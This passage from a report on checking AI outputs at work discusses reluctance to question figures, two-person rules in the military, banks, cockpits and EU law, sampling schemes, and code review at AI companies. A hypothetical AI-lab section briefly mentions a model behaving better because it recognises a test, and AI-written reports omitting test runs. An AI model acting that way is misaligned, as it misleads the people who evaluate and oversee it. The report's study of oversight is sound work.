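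Catching an error is useful only if somebody can correct it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed two bank branch managers who had seen an automated lending system fail to account for important context, such as a bankruptcy that followed a natural disaster. The managers had few ways to add the context or change the decision, but they still had to explain the decision to the customer. People in that position feel the consequences of an error but gain little by finding it, so *d* is close to zero for them however carefully they check.

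### Evidence on checking and challenging

Researchers have studied the reputation of people who use AI much more than the reputation of people who check its outputs. The most direct evidence on checking comes from hospitals and concerns nurses checking each other's work, not AI outputs.

Zhao and colleagues describe a study by Dickinson and others of 19 nurses at a children's hospital in New Zealand. Junior nurses hesitated to ask senior nurses for a check, often because they worried about annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. These worries match the two threats in Brown and Levinson's account almost exactly. The hospital promoted double-checking as best practice, but that was not enough to make junior nurses comfortable asking for it.

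Dickinson's study was small and qualitative, so it can't show how many checks the nurses skipped for this reason. But in some of the other studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, less experienced nurses were more likely to double-check, presumably because they were less sure of themselves. Juniors may benefit most from a check but also have the most to fear from asking for one.

The closest evidence on challenging AI comes from Lee and colleagues' interviews with 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management. A recruiting director told them that the AI's recommendation had become the starting point, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the team: "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." The doctors in the study didn't face this, because their profession expected them to evaluate the AI and override it when needed. This suggests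 that how hard it is to disagree depends less on the AI than on what a workplace treats as the default. But only five of the interviewees worked in management, and interviews cannot show how often people keep their doubts to themselves.

Asking where a number comes from often means admitting ignorance, and this may be getting harder. Canadian HR Reporter describes a November 2026 survey of 10,417 working adults by the AI vendor Use.ai, in which 56% said AI makes it feel riskier to admit not knowing something at work. The figure was 71% among those aged 18 to 29 and 44% among those aged 45 and over. In the previous six months, 37% of respondents had pretended to know something. About half (49%) said managers and colleagues expect them to ask AI before asking a person, which would make a question about an AI output especially awkward.

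Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, reports that the youngest workers in the Charter survey were more sceptical of AI. If both surveys are right, the age gap is unfortunate, because the people most inclined to question an AI output are also the most afraid of looking ignorant. Neither survey measured whether this fear stops anyone from checking.

### Evidence on using AI

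Most of the research is about what people think of colleagues who use AI. It is only indirectly relevant to checking, and an employer could easily draw the wrong lesson from it.

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers to identify the objects in 50 blurred images. For each image they chose an answer, saw an AI's answer, and could then switch to it. The AI was right 85% of the time, more often than any freelancer working alone. A human resources specialist would later score the freelancers, and a higher score improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. For a third of the freelancers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and the freelancers knew this.

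When the specialist could see how much freelancers relied on AI, the freelancers switched answers on 26.2% of images instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers but got no more of them right. They were also no better at judging when to follow the AI. Almog calculated that they would have lost about as much accuracy by rejecting some of the AI's answers at random.

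Almog explains this with a threshold. A freelancer who only wants to be right should switch to the AI's answer whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own. If they expect the specialist to hold each switch against them as much as a 10-point loss of accuracy, they will switch only when they are less than 75% sure. A freelancer who is 80% sure will then keep their own answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right.

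The fear of a penalty was realistic. When Almog had returning freelancers rate one another, they marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer, even though they earned more if they picked an accurate partner. Freelancers who learned that the specialist already knew about their strong record still avoided the AI just as much as the others.

The freelancers had nothing to check the AI's answers against, so they could only accept or reject them. Embarrassment about AI made them reject more answers, but it didn't make them better at telling which ones were wrong. Their reluctance would have done less harm if the AI had been less accurate. The experiment is a warning to employers who hope such embarrassment will make staff more careful.

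Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker found in 2026 that supervisors trust AI users less. Five of their six studies in *The Leadership Quarterly* were economic games with real money, and in the sixth, academic supervisors assessed real work by graduate students, according to Avi Blizovsky (2026) on the Israeli science site Hayadan. Holtz and Hobson (2026), in *The New Phase of AI Adoption is All About Behaviors*, report that in one experiment 68% of supervisors believed an employee's report of the time spent on a task if the employee had worked alone, but only 24% did if the employee had used AI.

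Part of that gap may be reasonable, because AI can shorten a task, which leaves more room to exaggerate the hours. But the supervisors also trusted AI users less when the employer allowed AI. This penalty shrank until it was no longer statistically significant only when the employer actively encouraged AI use. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, writes that the penalty applies even where employers encourage AI, but Blizovsky and Holtz and Hobson both report that encouragement reduced it. A small penalty may remain even then, because a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no effect.

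Other people judge AI users in much the same way. The Express Tribune's *Using AI tools like ChatGPT at work may harm your reputation* describes four experiments by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll with more than 4,400 participants. In them, people who used AI at work came across as lazier and less competent.

People who send colleagues bad AI work can lose their respect and trust. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, popularised the word "workslop" for low-effort AI output that wastes colleagues' time. According to The Decoder, 53% of the people they surveyed said workslop annoyed them and 22% said it offended them. About half thought less of the sender's creativity, ability or reliability, and 42% trusted the sender less.

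This gives people a reason to check their own AI output before they send it. Checking protects their standing, so their social cost in the decision rule is negative. It helps less when a colleague spots a suspicious figure afterwards. An author who knows how people see workslop may take a question about the figure as an accusation of having sent some.

### What people hide

The stigma on using AI gives people a reason not to pass on AI output blindly, but it also gives them a reason to hide that they used AI. In a survey for Arden University cited by Holtz and Hobson, 53% of workers said they don't tell their supervisors how they use AI. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using AI tools their employer had banned, though fear of breaking the rules may explain the secrecy better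 than stigma does.

When people hide their use of AI, their work is harder to check. A reviewer who believes that an experienced colleague wrote a market summary might check the arithmetic but not whether the cited reports exist, which they would check if they knew AI had drafted it. The employer also can't tell which kinds of work contain AI output, so it can't decide where checks would help most.

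An employer can reduce the stigma of using AI without lowering its standards. Reimann's research team suggested in The Conversation (2025) that people might lose less trust by disclosing AI use in workplaces that treat it as normal. The effect of encouragement in experiments by Meyers and colleagues is consistent with this. It would make sense for employers to encourage staff to say where AI helped, and to disapprove only of work that nobody checked.

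### Questions and signs

An employer can learn a good deal about the social cost of checking by interviewing members of a team individually. The interviewer should be someone outside the team's chain of command, since staff are unlikely to tell a manager that they are afraid to question that manager's work. Almog cites research showing that people under-report their use of AI even in a university survey, where little is at stake. It therefore helps to ask about colleagues as well as about the person in the room. Questions about particular events will also get more reliable answers than questions about whether people feel free to speak up. For example:

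- Think of the last AI output you had doubts about. What did you do next?
- What would you have done if a trainee had sent it to you? What if the head of department had?
- If you could have checked it without anyone finding out, would you have?
- How long would you look for the source of a figure before asking the person who sent it?
- If you had let an error through, what would have happened to you?
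- What happened the last time someone here questioned a figure that turned out to be right?
- When someone asks you where a number came from, what do you assume they are thinking?

The question about looking for the source gives a rough measure of how reluctant people are to ask. Someone who would rather search for 20 minutes than send a one-minute message is spending about 19 extra minutes to avoid asking. Some of that reluctance may be consideration for a busy colleague, so the interviewer should ask whether the answer depends on who sent the figure. If people would message a trainee at once but search for half an hour before messaging a director, rank is probably the reason.

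Records can show whether people behave as they say they do. If reviewers query junior staff's reports every week but never a director's, and clients keep finding errors in the director's reports, then better quality doesn't explain the difference. In the Arden University survey, 46% of workers said they fix colleagues' AI mistakes, so the version history of a shared document will probably contain some of these fixes. If those colleagues never heard about them, people may find it easier to fix an error than to mention it. The way people ask questions is also revealing, since those who expect trouble tend to apologise first, or to send a private message about a report that everyone else is discussing openly.

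Organisations can also compare how much people use AI with what they say about it. If a team's software accounts show heavy AI use but nobody mentions it in meetings, the team's members probably expect others to think less of them for using it. Chief Learning Officer's *The rise of AI shadow culture* advises managers to ask how someone used AI and which ideas were their own, without assuming the worst. Managers who describe their own use first will probably get franker answers.

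The employer should use the answers to decide what to change. If people say they would have checked if nobody could find out, concern about how others might react is stopping them. If they say they wouldn't have checked even in private, the employer should first give them more time to check or a stronger reason to care about the result.

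## What the two-person rule requires and how much of it carries over

If staff are willing to check AI outputs only when nobody will find out, an employer can remove the choice by requiring a second person for certain tasks. The strictest well-known version is the two-person rule, which allows a task to be done only when two qualified people are present, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. The US military applies it to nuclear weapons. Banks, airlines and European lawmakers have similar rules.

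### The Air Force's version

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (Instruction 91-104, 2013) is meant to prevent anyone acting alone from doing anything incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Units identify "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task.

Both people must know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. The Air Force must also have trained them, designated them for the task and certified them as reliable enough to work with nuclear weapons. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and a guard who controls the entrance can't form one with someone inside. Anyone unqualified may enter only with two qualified escorts, who should be able to recognise the visitor's mistakes.

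Team members have to enforce the rule until authorised colleagues relieve them or they have secured the weapon. If one of them starts to do something wrong, the other must immediately act to stop it. They must also report any deviation to a supervisor.

A violation occurs when someone alone in the zone has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not they touched it. If a technician spends five minutes alone beside a missile reading a newspaper, the unit has to report it. The Air Force does let someone use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon and the rest of the team knows where they are. A momentary lapse also doesn't count as a violation if nobody could have used it to tamper with the weapon.

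The instruction allows exceptions only when the safety rules for a particular weapon system specifically authorise a deviation, or when an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon's security. War exercises don't count as emergencies.

The U.S. Air Force replaced Instruction 91-104 in March 2020 with the longer *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which it revised in April 2022. Most of the rule survived, but its stated aim is now to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone person to do something wrong, which is more modest than making sure that nobody can.

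The new instruction also lets locks partly replace the second person. During some maintenance at missile sites, one qualified person may watch a door alone if it has two combination locks and nobody knows both combinations. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) describes a similar safeguard in missile silos, where a launch required two keys, too far apart for one person to turn both.

The two-person rule can still fail. In 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base loaded nuclear warheads onto a bomber by mistake.

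### Why the second person accuses nobody

Under the Air Force's rule, whether people need a partner depends on where they are and what they are doing. The requirements don't mention rank, so a senior officer needs a partner as much as a new technician does. Because anyone doing the same work in the same place would need one, assigning someone a partner doesn't show what anyone thinks of them, as a check prompted by doubt would.

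Defining a violation by opportunity has a similar advantage. An airman who reports that a colleague was alone with a weapon doesn't have to claim that the colleague did anything to it. Likewise, the analyst from the retail company could point out that the quarterly report went out without a second check, and wouldn't have to prove that the 12% was wrong.

This argument rests on how the rule works, because the instruction contains no evidence on how airmen feel about each other. The rule also leaves some awkwardness, since someone who stops a colleague mid-task is still telling them they are wrong, and certification is a judgment about individuals, so losing it presumably hurts. Members of the military who break the rule also violate military law, which gives them a reason to hide their lapses. An office would do better to copy the rule's universal requirement without the threat of punishment.

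### Dual control in banks

Banks call their version dual control. Opening a vault may require two employees, each with their own key or half of the combination. For large payments, one employee typically enters the details and another has to approve them before the bank sends the money.

The vault doesn't depend on either employee's judgment, because neither can open it alone even if the other isn't paying attention. Requiring a second employee to approve a payment also stops one employee from sending money alone, but it catches a wrong account number only if the second employee compares the number with the invoice instead of just clicking "approve". An employer that adds an approval button for AI-drafted reports should expect the same problem, because software can ensure that a second person approved a report but not that they opened the source spreadsheet.

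### The cockpit rule

Airlines adopted a two-person rule in which the second person usually can't judge the first person's work. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 4U9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps. Reuters' *Airlines introduce two-person cockpit rule after Alps crash* (2015) reports that airlines changed their rules within hours of learning that the crash was probably deliberate. The United States already required two crew members in the cockpit. EASA's *SIB 2015-04* (2015), a bulletin from the European aviation regulator, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or find an equivalent safeguard.

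When one of two pilots goes to the toilet, the second authorised person in the cockpit is usually a flight attendant. An attendant can open the door or call for help, and their presence might deter someone planning a crash. But few attendants could tell whether a pilot had just entered the wrong altitude.

Many pilots disliked the rule. The European Cockpit Association (2016), in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck*, objected that regulators had introduced it without a structured assessment of the threats and risks. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) reports almost 3,800 responses to a public survey, 86% of them from individual pilots. To give other groups more weight, EASA also analysed a selection of 268 responses. Of these, 165 did not consider the measure effective and appropriate, 81 did, and 22 had no opinion. Respondents who saw new risks mentioned distraction, weaker security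 and a lack of clear procedures for cabin crew in the cockpit. The survey recorded opinions, not accidents, and EASA warned that it might not represent the industry.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, EASA relaxed the recommendation in July 2016 and let airlines decide after assessing the risks. German airlines dropped the rule in April 2017. DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017) quotes their trade association as saying that an evaluation found no gain in security and identified other risks.

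In February 2024, the captain of a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville left the cockpit to use the lavatory, and 36 seconds later the first officer had a severe seizure. FlightGlobal reports that the first officer was alone for ten minutes and inadvertently operated switches and flight controls. Spanish News Today's *Co-pilot faints mid-flight to Seville as plane flies on* adds that the airline had dropped its two-person rule.

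EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) reinstated the recommendation in May. Based on the experience of countries and airlines with the rule, EASA now considers that any new risks it creates do not outweigh its benefits. The recommendation is still not mandatory, and national authorities may accept other equally safe measures. Incidents of this kind are so rare that neither EASA nor the German airlines could easily prove their case with accident figures.

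EASA has also clarified that the second person's role is to operate the door, prevent interference with the pilot and know when to raise the alarm. Their training covers how to respond to "obvious pilot incapacitation". A flight attendant can do all of this, because anyone can recognise incapacitation as obvious as a severe seizure.

A second person's presence is therefore enough when anyone in the room would notice a failure. The Air Force requires more, because only someone who knows the right steps for servicing a warhead would notice a wrong one. An error in an AI report is usually even harder to notice, and a manager who signs the report without knowing the subject or seeing the source is no more able to catch it than a flight attendant is to catch a wrong altitude.

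### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require a second person for one use of AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. The design must also enable these people to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since explaining automation bias to students only partly helped in Skitka's experiment.

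The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority, much like the Air Force's teams. They must be "natural persons", so a second AI system doesn't count.

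This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. That could be a large gap, because police and border guards are obvious users of face recognition. The explanatory note to the requirement, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 73*, also makes compliance fairly easy. One of the two people may be the system's operator, and automatically recording their separate verifications in the system's log may be enough.

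A log can show that two people confirmed a match, but not how carefully they looked at it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to test compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. Two log entries would satisfy a checklist, but to find out whether the two people catch false matches, somebody would have to test them with some.

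None of Article 14 applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it without changing its wording. For biometric identification and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, it is now 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An ordinary AI-drafted sales report is not high-risk under the Act, so employers can decide whether it needs a second person.

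### What carries over to AI outputs

Employers can copy much of the Air Force's rule with little change, but they will struggle with the parts that depend on what the second person knows.

| Air Force's rule | Equivalent for AI outputs | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The place and task trigger the rule | A step in the work triggers it, such as sending a report to a client | Yes |
| A lone opportunity is a violation | Staff report any output released without its required check, even if it was right | Yes |
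| The rules list exceptions in advance | The employer does the same, and a busy week is not an emergency | Yes |
| Either person must stop a wrong act | The checker can hold the document, whoever wrote it | Yes, if managers accept it |
| Each person can promptly detect a wrong act | The checker has the source and knows the subject | For some outputs |
| A written procedure defines the right act | Someone can establish the right answer | For parts of most outputs |
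| The acts are rare and grave | Staff produce AI outputs all day | For very few outputs |

An employer also has to decide who counts as the two people, and the AI should not be one of them. It resembles the unqualified visitor to a no-lone zone, whose work two qualified people have to watch. If one employee asks an AI system for a report and then reads it, the rule still requires a second person.

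Volume is the most obvious obstacle. If 20 people each produce 15 AI outputs a day and a second check takes ten minutes, the checks take 50 hours a day, or the full working day of about six people. No organisation would spend that much staff time checking meeting notes. The Air Force can justify pairing people because the tasks are few and a single mistake could be catastrophic.

The Air Force also has an easier standard to check against. It requires staff to perform nuclear safety procedures "exactly as written", and the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) allows deviation from established procedures only in an emergency. The second person can therefore compare each step with the written procedure. An AI-drafted plan to open a new shop might include last year's sales and a recommendation to choose one town over another, and only the sales can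 be looked up. It helps to separate the two, so that the checker verifies the sales and the people responsible for the decision debate which town to choose.

Sometimes the second person won't know enough to check even the factual parts, like the participants who missed most breaches of the reporting rules in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. This will probably become more common as AI systems take on work that only specialists understand. The employer can bring in a specialist, or ask for the work in a form that others can test, such as a calculation with every step shown. If neither is possible, recording that nobody checked the output is better than collecting a signature from someone who wasn't able to check it.

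The least obvious difference is what the rule protects against. Instruction 91-104 mentions incorrect acts, but its focus on tampering and personal reliability suggests the Air Force was mainly worried about sabotage by a lone insider. A second person is very effective against that, because both people would have to be willing to commit the sabotage. If one person in 1,000 would sabotage a weapon and the Air Force paired people at random, only about one pair in a million would consist of two saboteurs.

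Two honest people are much more likely to miss the same AI error. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and each checker misses 10% of them, while the other half are subtle and each checker misses 90%. One checker then misses 50% of all errors. Two checkers both miss 1% of the obvious errors and 81% of the subtle ones, or 41% overall, compared with 25% if every error were equally hard to spot. The second person mostly catches errors the first was likely to catch anyway. The 41% figure also assumes that neither checker works less hard because the other is there.

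### An example from an AI laboratory

An AI laboratory's decision whether to release a new model is closer to the Air Force's than most office work is, because it is rare and an error could do serious harm. Suppose a laboratory has sent its model 400 dangerous requests. An AI system graded the answers and wrote in a draft safety evaluation that the model refused 397 of the requests. A committee will use the evaluation to decide on the release.

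The laboratory could require two people to approve any safety evaluation before it goes to the committee. This would include evaluations by the head of safety, so nobody would have to doubt a colleague to start a check. The first person would be the researcher who ran the tests. The second should have run similar tests before, have access to all the answers and logs, and not report to whoever is responsible for the launch date.

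The second person would begin with factual checks. They can count the answers, confirm that the tests used the final version of the model, and search the logs for test runs that the draft leaves out, since Epoch AI found omissions of that kind in AI-written research reports. Then they can reread the answers that the AI grader marked as refusals. If five of the 397 were not refusals, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of the five only 56% of the time. Reading all 397 at two minutes each would take about 13 hours, which is far too long for a sales report but reasonable for a decision that the laboratory makes a few times a year. Some answers may need a chemist or a security expert to judge whether a polite refusal still gave away something dangerous.

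Other questions have no answer to look up, and the second person may know no more about them than the first. The 400 requests may not cover the ways people will misuse the model, and the model may have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. The second person's approval should therefore state which parts they verified, and the evaluation should list the rest as open questions for the committee. A signature alone could lead the committee to believe that somebody had confirmed the model was safe.

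The laboratory should write down its exceptions before it needs them. An attack on a model already in public use might qualify if the new release would stop it, and the second person could then do the check immediately afterwards. A competitor's launch or a promised release date wouldn't qualify. If the researcher sends an evaluation to the committee with neither the second approval nor an exception, the laboratory should record a deviation, even if every figure turns out to be right.

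If the second person finds a harmful answer among the supposed refusals, they have to hold the evaluation, even if the head of the laboratory has already praised it. They can say that the rule left them no choice, which should make holding it easier for them than it would be for the analyst. The head has to accept the rule in advance, though, because holding the evaluation achieves nothing if the head can release the model without it.

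## Choosing what gets checked so that no one is singled out

If an employer checked every AI output, nobody could take a check personally, but most employers can check only some of the work, and people will wonder why the checker picked theirs. Their conclusion depends on how the employer chooses what to check.

### What a check reveals

Suppose a checker distrusts 10% of colleagues and always checks their work. The checker also looks at each other colleague's work with probability *q*. If you learn that this person has checked your work, the chance that they distrust you is:

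P = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9q)

The fraction is the share of colleagues who are checked because of distrust divided by the share who are checked for any reason.

| q | Checks per 100 colleagues | Of those, distrusted | Chance that a check means distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 10 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 10 | 18% |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% |

When checks are rare, being checked is close to being accused, often wrongly. At *q* = 0.05, the checker trusts nearly a third of the people who get a check. When everyone gets a check, the chance that the checker distrusts a given person stays at 10%, so people can't infer anything about the checker's trust from being checked. People don't calculate these odds at work, but they notice whether checks are unusual and who gets them.

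A random draw also doesn't reveal whom the checker distrusts, as long as everyone has the same chance of being picked. Suppose the checker distrusts 10 of 100 colleagues. If a spreadsheet picks 20 of the 100 at random, about two of them will be people the checker distrusts, which is the same 10% as in the whole group. The employer pays for 20 checks instead of 100.

Checks become insulting again if the checker adds their own to the random draw. Suppose that, out of 100 colleagues, they check the 20 in the draw and also everyone they distrust. If that makes 28 checks, ten of them on distrusted colleagues, then 36% of the people checked are distrusted. If the employer publishes the draw, the eight distrusted colleagues who weren't in it will know that they were singled out. If the employer keeps the draw secret, they will still work it out, because someone who is checked three weeks in a row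 can be 93% sure that it isn't chance.

Sometimes, though, people have a good reason to check an output outside the draw even though they don't distrust its author, as the analyst at the retail company does. The employer can let staff add such outputs to the week's list, so that the checker reviews them with the rest. If the list has nine drawn outputs and one that a colleague added, an author who finds their work on it knows there is only a one-in-ten chance that it was the added one. This works only if additions are fairly rare and don't repeatedly involve the same person's work.

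Treating everyone alike makes checking less efficient, because some people are more careless than others. Suppose a tenth of the staff make a serious error in 10% of their outputs and the rest do so in 1%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the careless group produces 100, of which ten contain a serious error, and everyone else produces 900, of which nine do. Checking only the careless group would cover more than half the errors with a tenth of the effort of checking everything.

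An employer with records that clear should act on them openly, by telling the person and agreeing on closer review for a fixed period. Someone given extra checks without explanation would still work out the reason, which is a less kind way to learn it. Usually the checker has only an impression of who is careless, and because that impression may be wrong, the saving from targeted checks is smaller.

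### Four ways to choose

An employer can check everything, certain types of output, a random sample, or the work of junior staff. We can compare these rules using a hypothetical department that produces 200 documents a week, 20 of which go to clients. Junior staff write 30% of each kind. One document in 50 contains a serious error, which costs $5,000 in a client document and $100 in an internal one. Checking a document takes ten minutes.

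| Rule | Checks per week | Hours | Share of expected losses covered | What a check implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 200 | 33 | 100% | Nothing |
| Check client documents | 20 | 3 | 85% | The document matters |
| Check a random 20% | 40 | 7 | 20% | Nothing |
| Check junior staff's work | 60 | 10 | 30% | The author is junior |

The third and fourth columns depend on invented numbers, but the pattern will hold wherever a few outputs account for most of the risk. Checking everything wastes most of the effort. If a check catches 70% of errors, checking an internal document saves $1.40 on average, far less than the value of the ten minutes it takes.

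Of the four rules here, checking by type takes the least work, and it covers the outputs that cause most of the losses. Its weakness is that the employer has to know in advance which outputs matter. An internal figure can end up in a client presentation, and a director can decide to close a warehouse because of a routine summary. The types also need to be broad, because if only one person writes the returns report, a rule that covers returns reports singles that person out. The employer should define the types beforehand, because a manager who decides case by case what is "important" can apply the word to the work of anyone they distrust.

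A random sample misses most individual errors, so it is a poor way to protect any particular client, but it is better at finding habits. If 20% of documents are checked, someone who regularly passes on AI figures without opening the source has an 89% chance of having at least one of their first ten documents checked. Knowing this may also encourage authors to check their own work first.

The department could combine the two rules by checking all 20 client documents and a random 5% of the other 180, which makes 29 checks and takes just under five hours. The random checks add little protection by themselves, but they give the employer a chance of noticing that a supposedly minor type of document is full of errors.

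Checking only junior staff's work covers no more of the losses per check than checking at random. Experience does help. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, it made radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but even the very experienced got more than half of those cases wrong. Even if junior staff in the imaginary department made twice as many errors as senior staff, checking only the juniors' work would cover 46% of the losses. It would also exempt executives and managers, who in the Charter survey were about twice as likely as other staff to trust AI over their own judgment.

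In the model, people learn nothing new about anyone from a seniority rule, because everyone already knows who is junior. But the rule does harm indirectly, because once only junior people's work is checked, a check becomes a mark of low rank. Asking to see the source for a director's figure then becomes ruder than before. The rule would therefore worsen the analyst's problem, which was the head of department's endorsement.

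### Senior sign-off at Amazon

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers. According to Rogelberg's (2026) summary of the report in *‘Proceed with caution’*, the retail site had suffered several outages, and the senior vice-president Dave Treadwell emailed staff about a meeting that would introduce this and other safeguards.

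Amazon said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) reports that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of an internal document for the meeting. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and someone had deleted this from the second. Whether Amazon planned the sign-off rule remains in dispute.

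A rule requiring a senior engineer's approval might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon linked to an AI tool. According to Amazon, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer who trusted the same wiki could have approved the same change. The engineer needed a check against the current state of the system, which a colleague of any rank could have made.

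Amazon has also described or reportedly adopted rules that depend on the work instead of the worker. After an interruption at its cloud business, AWS, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems customers are using. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, reports a temporary policy of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 "Tier-1" retail systems, which can directly affect customers. That report need not contradict Amazon's denial, which was about engineers who use AI tools. A rule tied to a critical system applies to every engineer, however senior, and nobody can avoid it by keeping quiet about having used AI.

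### How AI laboratories review code

Programmers were reviewing one another's code long before AI could write it. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and usually a colleague reviews it before the team merges it into the shared code. If every pull request gets a review, getting one doesn't imply that anyone suspects a problem, though programmers still argue about the comments.

AI has made it harder for people to review everything. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the AI company's deputy head of information security, writes that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and that its AI, Claude, writes about 80% of the code they merge. Clinton says the company found that it could move only as fast as people could review.

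Anthropic first used AI to help human reviewers. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system that reviewed nearly every pull request and raised the share with substantive comments from 16% to 54%. Approving the change was "still a human call".

The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, puts every pull request through automated tests, an AI review for bugs and a separate security review, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). A classifier then rates the risk of the change and decides whether nobody, one person or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, so many changes will reach users without a second person reading them.

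Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the team was also improving its tests and AI reviewers, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the risk tiers. The reversal rate also leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

Clinton describes much the same approach across Anthropic. The company sorts its code by risk, requires strict human approval for entire codebases, and has people review a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. Like the imaginary department, it combines stakes and sampling, but at a much larger scale. Anthropic does single out new AI reviewers, which can only post comments for human approval until they have proved reliable. Such close supervision would be awkward to impose on a human colleague, but it causes no social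 friction when applied to a program.

OpenAI also runs AI-assisted review on all its internal pull requests, according to Trębacz's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which warns that developers may come to rely on these reviews too much. On one OpenAI project, human review is optional and AI agents do almost all the reviewing. Under the model, an optional human review could become an insult again, because a colleague who chooses to read a change must have had some reason. The offence may be milder when the developer only described the task and an AI agent wrote the code.

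These companies sell the tools they describe, and they say little about how engineers feel about the reviews. Trębacz reports that 80% of reactions to OpenAI's system were positive, but that doesn't show whether routine review makes anyone feel less singled out. The companies agree that a cheap automated check should cover every change. Anthropic advises its customers to put all pull requests through the same reviews and to keep requiring approval from whoever is responsible for the code.

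An office could copy this by having software compare every figure in a document with the linked spreadsheet and asking a person to check only the documents that matter most. If a classifier picks those documents, it should not use the author's name, rank or past errors. Otherwise it would bring back the distrusted 10% without anyone being able to see that it had done so.

### Nurses who check everyone's work

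The best evidence on how people feel about universal checks comes from hospitals. For *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) surveyed 389 nurses in the cancer departments of three Swiss hospitals, and 274 replied. All three hospitals required a double-check of every chemotherapy drug, whoever had prepared it.

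Nearly all the nurses (95%) said it was reassuring to know that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. Evidently, people can feel supported by having their work checked. The survey also found that 90% could criticise a colleague who was inattentive during a double-check, and only 7% thought they did too many checks.

Two-thirds of the nurses (66%) also said that they are particularly vigilant when a drug requires a double-check, because the requirement must mean that the drug is dangerous. They drew a conclusion about the drug and not about a colleague, which is what should happen when the type of work triggers the check.

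The survey is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it. It had no comparison group of nurses whose colleagues chose when to check, and it didn't ask whether anyone felt distrusted. Chemotherapy can kill a patient, so a nurse might welcome a second check under almost any rule, whereas few people worry that much about a quarterly report. The nurses may also have liked double-checking because they were used to it. Schwappach and colleagues cite a study by O'Connell and others of a hospital that dropped double-checking. Nurses there strongly opposed single checks beforehand, but a year and a half later they welcomed them and felt more accountable. Staff who dislike a new checking rule may also come to accept it.

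Universal checks have a drawback that the model leaves out. In the same survey, 28% of the nurses agreed that the double-check is often a superficial routine in everyday practice, and 33% often felt distracted when a colleague called them over to do one. A check that implies nothing about anyone can also seem unimportant. This is a further reason to require checks only where an error would do real harm.

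*Medical error in neonatal units* (Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to support checking everything. It reports a survey of 89 Italian units that treat newborns. Of the 34 units where a second nurse checked the preparation of high-risk drugs only, 24 reported five or more medication errors a year, compared with eight of the 30 where a second nurse checked all drugs. The odds of reporting that many errors were six times as high in units that checked only high-risk drugs (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 18.6).

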